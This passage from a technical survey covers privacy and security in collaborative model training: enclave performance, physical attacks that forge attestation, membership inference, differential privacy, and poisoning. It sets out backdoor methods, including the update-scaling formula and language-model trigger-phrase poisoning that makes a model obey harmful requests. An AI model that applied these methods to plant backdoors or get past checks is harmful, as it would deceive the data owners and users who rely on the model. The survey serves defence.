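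*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares the same work with and without protection on one machine with eight GPUs. Its authors, who work for the company Confidential.ai, assumed that the protection works and measured only its effect on performance.

| Work | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model of 41 billion weights on eight GPUs | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% more time |
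| The same, with some of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% more time |
| Training a model of about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each word | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% more time |
| Running a finished model of 229 billion weights on four GPUs | 2,458 tokens/s | 2,420 tokens/s | 1.5% less output |
| Running a finished model of 8 billion weights on one GPU, with software not adapted for protection | 11,137 tokens/s | 6,805 tokens/s | 39% less output |

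The GPUs calculate at nearly full speed in protected mode but lose time encrypting the data that passes between chips. When eight GPUs train a large model, they constantly exchange partial results over links that encryption slows by 10 to 18%, and no software setting removes this slowdown. Slower links matter less when a trained model is generating an answer, because the GPUs then spend more of their time waiting for memory.

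The 39% loss comes mostly from software. In protected mode, the GPU waits while each new piece of text is copied out, unless the software does the copying in the background. Moving the copying to the background cut the loss on one GPU to below 1%. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64, so a buyer needs to know which chip and software a quoted figure refers to.

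The hospitals' lung network would probably fit on a single GPU, so training it would not need the links between GPUs. Data enters a protected GPU at up to about ten gigabytes a second, so loading 10,000 scans of one megabyte each would take a second or two per pass. A training run spread over several machines would have more overhead. In protected mode, network cards cannot write directly into a GPU's memory, so the data has to pass through the main processor. The benchmark does not measure how much time this adds.

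### When the model is secret too

CalTrain assumes that the participants agree on the network and the training program and can inspect both. But some projects involve a secret model. For example, a biotechnology company may want to train its own drug-discovery model on hospitals' data without showing anyone how the model works.

In *Citadel* (2021), each data owner has an enclave that computes updates on its data, and the model's owner has another that combines them. Masks hide the individual updates and cancel out when the updates are added, as in secure aggregation. With many enclaves, training took less than 1.73 times as long as without them. Chen and colleagues point out that the model's owner must still reveal part of its method, because data owners have to inspect the code that handles their records. They also note that Citadel does not protect against data owners who collude with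 the model's owner.

The Citadel++ system accepts training code that only its owner has read. Because the code could be malicious, the system runs each training step in a fresh process with no network connection, an empty workspace and only the records for that step. The code can output only its update, and it cannot store records from one step to the next.

Citadel++ also uses an additional enclave to create masks that add up to random noise instead of zero, which gives the model differential privacy. Under secure aggregation, A and B could subtract their own shares of the noise, leaving C with less protection. In Citadel++ no hospital sees the noise, so C keeps the full protection even if A and B collude with each other and with the model's owner.

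Chen and colleagues report training steps 7 to 543 times as fast as those of Pencil, a cryptographic system, on ordinary processors, and up to 113 times as fast on GPUs. Their system was about as fast as federated learning with noise but no enclaves. The large ratios come from small networks trained on digits and small photographs, since Pencil could not run the language model in the tests. On the smallest network with small batches, Pencil was slightly faster on a GPU. Locking in the code had an overhead of 44% on that network but 3.6% on the language model, because the fixed work of starting processes and copying models matters less when each step takes longer.

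Citadel++ keeps the model secret from the data owners, who might sell access to their records instead of receiving the model. The three hospitals each want the model, so they would need to adapt the arrangement.

### What happens after the enclave starts

Attestation describes the program at the moment it was loaded. Chen and colleagues note that the signed report for a confidential virtual machine often covers only the firmware that starts first. The operating system and training program load later, and whoever manages the machine can install other software afterwards without changing the report. Citadel++ makes each startup stage check the hash of the next and removes the means of logging in.

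Cloud companies run much of their software with Kubernetes, a system for managing many programs at once. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can enter a running confidential virtual machine with one standard command and act as its most powerful user. Their remedy is to give the decryption keys only to the training program, after a separate check of that program, and to block attempts to copy its memory.

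Locking everyone out is impractical because people adjust training as it runs, by watching the loss, changing the learning rate and looking at the examples that the model gets wrong. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, propose dividing the protected machine in two. An engineer types commands into one half, while the other half holds the data, runs the commands and releases only what the data owners' rules allow. The system also produces a proof that the session followed those rules, without revealing the engineer's code. Fine-tuning a language model this way took less than 5% longer. This would be a useful compromise for hospitals that hire an outside company to run the training, since someone has to be able to find out why the model isn't learning.

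### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in Intel and AMD servers. All three use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the method to the newer DDR5.

The attacks exploit weaker protection that chip makers accepted in exchange for larger enclaves. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes on desktop chips to a terabyte on server chips, but gave up some protections to do so. Server chips encrypt the same data in the same memory location identically every time, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. The large enclaves that can hold a whole network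 are therefore easier to attack in this way than the small one CalTrain used.

Earlier work had put the cost of watching memory like this at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that device costs under 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. All three attacks require access to the hardware, so a remote hacker without it cannot carry them out. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Those who could carry out the attacks include the company that owns the server, its maintenance staff and a government that can get into the building.

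In the worst result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that any program is running in an enclave. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation with work that ran outside any protection, by using a report from a GPU in another computer. If the hospitals' cloud company used such an attack, each hospital would find the signature valid and send its decryption key to a program that saved the scans. Avent and colleagues preferred to send only updates because of failures like this.

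Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) called WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption and said it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said an extra integrity mode on newer chips helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that software or firmware updates cannot repair the flaw behind Battering RAM, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption of existing chips.

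These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier documents, but some systems rely on enclaves for more than the chip makers promise. Schambach and colleagues count memory probing among the attacks that their platform should withstand, yet they tested it on Intel's Xeon 6 processors, which Intel lists among those that TEE.fail affects. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) go further and rent out machines that belong to anonymous strangers. Each machine has to pass a joint check of its processor and GPUs before it gets the key to its disk. It must then be verified again about every 72 minutes, from the same internet address. Repeating the verification makes it harder to copy the disk to another computer but does not show whether the owner has opened the case. Two of the paper's six authors work for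 Intel.

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. This rules out saving money by hosting the enclave in one of the three hospitals. If hospital A hosted it, A's staff would have both the physical access and the control of the operating system that the TEE.fail attack requires, and B and C would be relying on A's honesty. A large cloud company is a safer host because it has guarded buildings, a reputation to protect and little to gain from the chest scans. The enclave still keeps out remote intruders and most of the company's administrators, but the hospitals need a contract to protect them against the few people who can open the server.

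## What the finished model reveals to the parties who receive it

Masks, secret shares and enclaves protect the hospitals' scans only until training ends. Each hospital then receives the whole model unencrypted, and these protections don't limit what it can learn from the model about the others' scans.

A partner is therefore the best-placed attacker. Hospital A has all of the model's weights, can run the model millions of times without anyone noticing, and knows exactly how the hospitals trained it. It also has 5,000 scans of the same kind and can train other models on them for comparison.

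### Testing for a known record

Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. A network usually has a lower loss on records it trained on than on new ones, so the simplest attack computes the loss on a candidate record and guesses "member" if it is low. The attack wrongly guesses "member" for easy records outside the training data, because any good network has a low loss on them.

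The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, accounts for how hard each record is to fit. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the candidate record and some without it, and compares their losses on that record with the joint model's. Suppose an odd-looking scan has a loss of about 0.2 in models that trained on it and about 1.5 in the others. If the joint model's loss on it is 0.3, the scan was very probably in the training data. For a routine scan, both groups might average 0.1, so the joint model's loss would not show whether the scan was used.

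Researchers report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a given false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). They also report the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion weights. When they trained on each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.55 for the largest model. But when they trained a small model for two passes over half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The hospitals would train on their 10,000 scans many times, so their model is closer to the second case.

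Drug makers have direct evidence that a finished model can reveal its training data. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, attacked networks that predict the properties of molecules, using only the networks' outputs. One network had trained on 859 molecules to predict which ones pass from the blood into the brain. One attack, LiRA, identified 23 of them with no false positives, when guessing would find about two. Adding a second attack raised the number to 53. Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer of the two classes, and Krüger and colleagues note that rare classes are often the most valuable in drug discovery.

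The attacks found a smaller share of the training data in larger datasets, which ranged up to 137,853 molecules. Networks that read a molecule as a graph of atoms leaked about two-thirds less than the others, with no clear loss of accuracy. These attacks need only the model's outputs, so a consortium would not stop them by keeping the weights on a server and answering its members' queries.

A partner in a federated project sees more than the finished model. *HE-OFT* (2026) cites an experiment in which an observer who combined a client's updates from every round identified 25.3% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a single snapshot, the observer identified 0.18%, barely better than guessing. Partners see the joint model after every round but not each other's separate updates, so their access falls between these two cases.

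### Do partners lack the records to test?

Gu and colleagues accepted that CalTrain's participants can query the finished model and inspect its weights. But they argued that membership inference does not apply to these participants, because an attacker needs a record to test whether it was used in training, and no participant has another's records.

Hospital A can't test whether a chest scan was in hospital C's training data without having that scan, and its own scan of the same patient is a different picture. This mostly protects chest scans, but the protection fails where the parties' records overlap. A payment from one bank to another appears in the books of both. Two hospitals that sequence the same patient's genome get almost the same record. Drug companies test many compounds that have appeared in papers and patents, so a rival can run the published compounds through the model and learn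 which of them a partner has been studying.

Partners can also guess records and test whether they were in the training data, but this works only with a short list of guesses. When Krüger and colleagues allowed ten false positives, LiRA found 100 of the 859 molecules, which is about 12% of members at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. Suppose a rival tests 1,000 published compounds, of which 100 are in a partner's data. At those rates it gets about 12 correct hits and 10 false ones, which is useful intelligence. If it instead tests a million generated variants of a known drug, and the same 100 are among them, the 12 correct hits come with about 11,000 false ones. Two companies working on the same protein can often write a short enough list.

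### Recovering records nobody supplied

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a random image and adjusts it until the model assigns it to a chosen category with high confidence. The attacker does not need a candidate record. Like the generator attack of 2017, this produces a typical member of the category, so it does most harm when the category is a single person. Gu and colleagues conceded that inversion applies to CalTrain. Researchers had shown in 2015 that it works on decision trees and shallow networks, and Gu and colleagues speculated that depth would make it much harder. NIST has since described attacks that recover training images from the weights alone, so a consortium cannot rely on depth for protection.

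Language models can reproduce their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. A model that assigned each token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so a high probability for the whole passage is strong evidence of memorisation. Most of the 14 models tested had not memorised most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B could write out the first *Harry Potter* book almost verbatim from the book's first few words.

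The same details often recur in patient records, and a long-term patient's phone number could easily occur in 50 letters. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, then gave the tuned models the text that came before each one. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B completed at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only for details that had appeared 50 times.

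Hospitals can remove such details first, but not reliably. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), which simulates three medical data owners, cites a test in which none of three off-the-shelf tools removed every identifier from medical records.

### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits all of these attacks at once by making the training random. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one record is missing from one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

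Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, the hospitals would be almost equally likely to get the same model with or without a given patient's scan. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. The inequality must hold whichever dataset has the extra record.

The definition limits membership inference. Let S be the set of all models that would make the attacker answer "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most about 0.74% of members when ε is 2, and 15% when ε is 5. When ε is 10, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee at that false-positive rate. The limit holds for any attacker, even one that has every other record in the dataset, so it suits a threat from partners.

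The standard way to achieve it is differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
2. Measure each gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise with a spread of σC to every entry.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

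As a formula, with B for the batch size, g_i for the gradient of record i and z for the noise:

g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + z)

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and a batch of two scans has gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while the second has length 0.5 and stays the same. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.7), the total becomes (0.5, 1.9) and the average is (0.25, 0.95). Clipping ensures that no scan can move the total by more than 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. The noise badly distorts an average over two scans, but in a batch of 1,000 it would change each entry by less than 0.001. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all steps, so longer training needs more noise for the same ε.

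In experiments by Noor and colleagues, clipping alone did not prevent extraction. It raised the number of repetitions needed to extract half of the details from 10 to 50 for LLaMA and from 10 to 20 for Gemma-2, and made no difference for Gemma-3. When they also added noise, for an ε of 5, they extracted nothing from any model, even after 50 repetitions.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers whatever the hospitals treat as a single unit. According to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), changing the data of t individuals multiplies ε by t, and the same rule applies to t records of one person. If each scan has an ε of 1, a patient with 12 scans is protected only at an ε of 12. A phone number that appears 50 times at an ε of 5 per record has a total ε of 250, which makes the formal guarantee worthless, even though Noor and colleagues' attacks failed.

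A hospital can fix this for its own patients by clipping all of a patient's scans together. A patient treated at both A and C could still have twice the intended ε. To prevent that, the hospitals would have to match their patient lists.

Some designs try to hide a whole party, as *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes for banks and hospitals. Hiding a whole participant works for phones because there are so many of them. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google trains the language models in its Android keyboard. Each round combines updates from 6,500 phones, with noise 5.16 times the clipping limit. They measure the strength of the signal by dividing the number of phones by the noise multiple, which gives about 1,260. For five drug makers and the same noise, the figure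 is about 1, so the noise would overwhelm the updates. The companies would need even more noise, because each would take part in every round, whereas each phone took part in at most 3 of 5,000.

Hiding a whole party also conflicts with the purpose of collaborating. The model must come out almost the same without AbbVie's structures, but the other companies joined because those structures would improve it.

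Protecting single records is not enough for drug makers. A company with 300 structures of one protein may care little about revealing any one of them but a great deal about revealing that it is working on that protein. Because ε is multiplied by the number of records a secret depends on, an ε of 1 per structure becomes 300 for this secret.

### Who adds the noise

The hospitals can add noise in three places. The table compares them for three hospitals that want noise with a spread of σ to protect each record.

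| Who adds the noise | Spread of the noise in the total | What hospital C relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital adds the full amount to its own update | 1.73σ | Its own noise, whatever the others do |
| Each hospital adds a share, and secure aggregation hides the separate updates | σ | The other hospitals' shares; only 0.58σ protects it if A and B collude |
| An enclave adds it to the total | σ | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine |

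An enclave can also store the noise it adds, so it can add extra noise at one step and subtract part of it at the next. Chen and colleagues use this in Citadel++ to hide the intermediate updates more thoroughly, while keeping the final model's accuracy and privacy about the same.

Noise makes the model less accurate, so whoever adds it has a reason to add less. A hospital that adds too little endangers only its own patients if the noise is meant just for its own update, but it weakens the protection for everybody's patients if each hospital adds part of a shared total.

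### Proving that the noise was there

Nobody can tell from a finished model whether the trainer added the promised noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Apple had switched off differential privacy in one component of a system that was supposed to use it. Cryptographic proofs could verify that the noise was added, but they can take over 1,000 times as much computation as the training, even for a model of 10 million weights. Training language models entirely inside a protected main processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as normal.

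Ge and colleagues' own design added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time. Ordinary GPUs compute and clip the gradients, while an enclave on the main processor adds the noise, keeps the model, and recomputes randomly chosen steps to catch false results. If the enclave rechecked one step in twenty, a trainer who falsified 50 steps would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 200 steps would have about a 0.004% chance. Falsifying fewer than 50 steps gave little or no gain in accuracy in the attacks they tried, though they don't claim to have tried every possible attack.

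The GPUs in this design are unprotected, so whoever runs them can read the records. The design would suit a hospital that trains on its own machines and wants to prove to a regulator or partner that it added its noise, but it would not suit a cloud company that trains on pooled scans.

Google's keyboard system lets outsiders check that it adds noise. Phones encrypt their data under a policy that names the exact training program, and the enclaves that hold the decryption keys release them only to that program. Google publishes the program in a public log before any phone uploads, so anyone can read the code. An operator who could restart the program and release the same round several times with fresh noise could average the noise away, so the system lets a failed run resume only from a point after its last release.

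Phones used to compute the updates themselves, whenever they were idle and charging. Now the enclaves hold all the data and can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible, which reduces the noise needed. The new English model used about a third of the earlier privacy budget and performed as well as the old one in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. By the standard conversion, with a δ of one in 100,000, ε fell from about 6.1 to 3.4. So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million weights. The system's guarantee depends on enclaves that someone with access to the machine may be able to break.

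### The cost in accuracy

The clearest measurement for small groups comes from a contest that NIST ran in 2025. Four simulated clients trained a network to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was the server, helped by one client, and it had to work out which client, if any, each of 73 plants belonged to. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best against the networks with weak or no protection.

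The attack was right for 53% of the plants without noise, 38% at an ε of 200, and 25% at an ε of 10. Random assignment scores about 26%. The attack targeted each client's own network, which reveals more about that client's plants than a joint model would. Clients in the contest also trained for 100 passes, which favoured the attacker.

De Carvalho Bertoli then simulated the joint training to see how the noise affected accuracy. The table lists the results alongside those for two language models.

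| Source | Task | Unit and ε | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Carvalho Bertoli | Seed colour, four categories | One plant, 200 | About 93% | 80–85% |
| de Carvalho Bertoli | The same | One plant, 10 | About 93% | 16–47% |
| Noor and colleagues | Sorting news into four topics, LLaMA-3.2-1B | One example, 3 | 90.1% | 75.3% |
| *VaultGemma* (2025) | Trivia questions, 1 billion weights | 1,024 tokens, 2 | 39.8 (Gemma 3, same size) | 11.2 |

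The soybean network was close to useless at an ε of 10 and still leaked at 200. Better results are possible with far more data, as Google's VaultGemma shows. Its batches averaged about 518,000 pieces of text. A test on about a million training samples found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of unprotected models from about five years earlier.

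The hospitals' 10,000 scans are much closer in number to the soybean data than to the web data. The hospitals would probably do best to start from a public image model and add noise only while tuning it, so that the model has less to learn from the private data. The VaultGemma team warns that this leaves the public model's original training data unprotected, but that data doesn't come from the hospitals' patients.

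### Attacking the model before release

Consortia can also test a model by attacking it, as the team behind the drug makers' joint model did. Apheris states that such tests confirm that its network's models don't leak, but it doesn't name the attacks or give their success rates. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for finding patterns in gene activity across institutions, lets each client run membership inference on its own data after training, then block the release and withdraw if too much can be inferred from the model. This is sensible because only the client knows for certain which records were used in training. However, blocking the release is useless if the partners have already copied the model, and in ordinary federated averaging they receive the current model every round, including nearly finished versions.

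An attack that succeeds proves that the model leaks, and even gives a minimum for ε. The limit on membership inference, turned around, gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

In the soybean contest, at an ε of 200, de Carvalho Bertoli's attack identified 4 of the 13 plants in one client's training data, with at most one false positive among 103 other plants. Taken at face value, this implies an ε of at least about 3.5. The true exposure lies between that and the guaranteed upper limit of 200, but 13 training plants are too few to estimate it precisely.

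An attack that fails proves much less, because a different attack might succeed. On the same soybean network, a version of LiRA found no members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a consortium that had used only LiRA would have judged the model safe. Tests for text extraction have the same problem. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes. Testing for one kind of leak also doesn't rule out another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could identify a text as training data and how easily the attacker could extract it.

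Averages can also hide the people most at risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.61 when an attacker saw only the merged result from all institutions, and stresses that this figure comes from one standard attack and is not a worst-case limit. When the attacker saw each institution's own result, the AUC rose from 0.61 with 130 donors per institution to 0.98 with 20. A useful test report would therefore give results for the smallest party and the rarest category, at a low false-positive rate.

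Strong tests of large models take a lot of computing. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most of their experiments. The five drug makers trained their joint model on 80 processors for close to a month, so training 128 reference versions on the same processors would take about ten years. Fewer would be enough for a reasonable test, since Hayes and colleagues' AUC rose by only 7.6% between 8 reference models and 64, but even eight would take most of a year.

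## Poisoned contributions and tracing them to their source

Poisoning means contributing false data or false updates to damage a joint model or steer it. People soon notice a damaged model because its accuracy falls. They may never notice a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If hospital C's records trained the lung model to classify any scan with a small white mark in one corner as healthy, the model could still pass every accuracy test hospitals A and B ran.

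Nobody outside hospital C can check its scans for the marks, and most of C's own staff may not know about them. The hospital may be honest and the culprit a single employee. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose ordinary jobs let them add poisoned records.

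### Sending false updates

In federated learning, an attacker can write its update directly instead of only choosing the data behind it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed how much this helps the attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Their attacker trains a model that does the agreed task well and also contains a backdoor, then enlarges its update so that averaging does not dilute the backdoor.

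Suppose the joint model has a weight of 0.80 and hospital C wants it to be 0.50. C's update counts for a fifth of the average because it holds 2,000 of the 10,000 scans, so C sends a change of −1.50 instead of −0.30. Late in training, A and B barely change the weight, so the average moves by 0.2 × (−1.50) = −0.30, which is what C wanted. In general, C sends

(X − G) / p

where G is the current joint model, X is the model C wants and p is C's share of the average. If C does this for every weight, its own model replaces the joint one.

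In simulations, a single attacker in a single round brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. One backdoor could make an image classifier label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, without anyone altering the photographs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who sent crafted updates reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor. It took 400 attackers to do the same by only poisoning their training data.

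One advantage of pooling data in an enclave is that the agreed program computes every update, so a participant can supply bad records but cannot increase their effect.

Later work suggests that the threat varies more than it first appeared. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor can fade as honest training continues. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that several attacks became unstable or visibly harmed the model in simulations of realistic conditions. They also calculated that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control at least 71 to be 99% sure of having at least four in the round.

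Their simulations cover phones, and the risk is much higher in small groups. Hospital C takes part in every round, so it doesn't depend on being randomly selected. It can also wait until the last round to submit a poisoned update, because no honest training follows.

### How much bad data is enough

*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studied an attacker that can alter only its own records, in a setting similar to the hospitals'. Ten parties send data to a trusted server, which trains a joint model and gives it to a party only if it beats a model trained on that party's data alone.

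The attacker picks an attribute and a label and creates a false link between them. Hayes and Ohrimenko give the example of a bank that contaminates a shared mortgage model so that it rejects applicants of one race or gender. Rival banks that use the model reject these applicants, and the malicious bank gains them as customers.

They measured how often the model gave the attacker's label to records with the chosen attribute:

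| Data and false link | No contaminated records | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Census records: Black people have little education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit cards: single men default | 11% | 23% |
| News posts: the word "Computer" means baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News posts: the word "BMW" means baseball | 0% | 38% |

If ten parties hold equal amounts of data, 5% of all records is half of one party's data, which is a lot to falsify. But the contaminated model still beat the models the parties could train alone, so the server would have released it to everyone.

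Other experiments suggest that an attacker may need far fewer records, and that adding honest data may not protect the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

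Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and estimated that poisoning a health-care model usually takes 100 to 500 samples, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60% of the time. If that holds for the lung model, poisoning 5% to 25% of hospital C's 2,000 scans would be enough, and adding ten more honest hospitals would not weaken the attack. They also estimated that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice, and over a year in federated learning. Those delays are guesses from hypothetical scenarios, because there are no documented incidents to measure.

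*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites a contrary result that mislabelled data can have little effect in federated training, because averaging with other parties' updates dilutes it. Both findings can be true, because Souly and colleagues mixed poison into one pool of data and the model trained on it step after step, while federated averaging weakens a whole local run at once. But a group of three dilutes poison far less than a group of thousands, so hospitals should not rely on dilution.

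### Averages that ignore outliers

The oldest defence replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values have little effect on. Suppose the hospitals propose changes of 0.02, −0.01 and −1.50 for one weight. The average is about −0.50, but the median, the middle value, is −0.01. The server can take the median separately for each weight.

Krum, a method from 2017, instead selects the update closest to its neighbours. If there are n parties and at most f are malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. Suppose five drug makers, at most one of them malicious, propose changes of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and −0.90. Each score uses two neighbours. The scores are about 0.003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.27 and 2.46, so Krum picks 0.22.

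The company that proposed 0.60 may be honest. It may have structures of an unusual protein that nobody else studies, and Krum has discarded its contribution. Companies pool data because their partners have something different, so Krum can discard what they joined to get. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ. They also found that Krum can make their attack stronger. Because Krum keeps one update and drops the rest, an attacker that crafts an update near the middle can have it adopted whole.

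Krum's guarantee also excludes very small groups, because it requires n to be at least 2f + 3, which means five parties to tolerate one attacker. With three hospitals and one attacker, n − f − 2 is zero, so there are no neighbours to compare. All such methods also assume an honest majority. *FedLAD* (2025) tested several, including Krum, and attacks on all of them succeeded far more often once more than half the parties were malicious.

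The evidence on newer filters is mixed. The 2026 review reports several that cut backdoors to near zero without lowering accuracy on clean data, while SparseFed lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points. But Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that training-time defences often failed when clients' data differed a lot or there were many attackers. Honest clients' data can differ that much, for example when one hospital serves a rural, elderly population.

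Hayes and Ohrimenko tried simpler checks, such as measuring accuracy separately for each label, comparing the parties' distributions, and retraining with one party left out, but none was reliable enough as a general defence. They instead trained a second network to identify which party a record came from, using the joint model's predictions. The joint model learns to do its task while making the second network fail, so it cannot rely on patterns found in only one party's data. This reduced the contamination even when the attacker controlled seven of ten parties.

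In a test that divided census records among nine parties by occupation, the method reduced accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. The second network's success at identifying the party fell from 64.2% to 19.3%, where guessing gives 11.1%. In principle, the method has the same weakness as Krum. If only hospital C sees a certain lung disease, the true signs of that disease appear only in its data, so training pushes the model to ignore them.

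### Checking an update that nobody may see

The median and Krum require access to each update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a participant can still vouch for a hidden update with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

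The usual statement is that the update is not too large. Suppose no hospital may change a weight by more than 0.1 in a round. C's update counts for a fifth of the average, so C can move the joint weight by at most 0.02 per round. Moving it by 0.30 would take at least 15 rounds, during which A and B can pull it back.

The proof starts with a commitment, a number that fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to x, a hospital picks a random number r and publishes gˣ · hʳ, using public numbers g and h. The random r hides x, and the hospital cannot feasibly find a different x that fits the same published number. Multiplying the three hospitals' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so the server can check the total once it learns the sum of the random numbers. Each hospital then proves that its committed values stay within the limit.

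In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), parties scale every update to the same length and commit to each entry, so they can prove that the length is right, apart from small rounding errors. Special signatures stop a party from submitting twice. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) guarantees that colluding cheats can affect the total only by misreporting their values within the allowed range. Its protocol takes three rounds of messages regardless of the number of clients, compared with more than six for the closest earlier system.

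The protocol was designed for large numbers of devices, with parameters set for at most 5% corrupt clients, whereas one corrupt hospital in three is 33%. Three hospitals could manage with a simpler protocol that stops the round when a proof fails, since they can call each other to ask what happened.

*ByzSFL* (2025) goes further than a size limit by building on FLTrust, an earlier rule that gives an update more weight the more closely its direction matches a trusted reference. Each party computes the weight for its own update and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. Producing the reference requires trusted data, and hospitals that already had a clean dataset representing all their patients would have less need to collaborate.

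None of these proofs examines the records, so honest training on mislabelled scans can still pass every one.

### CalTrain's record of each example

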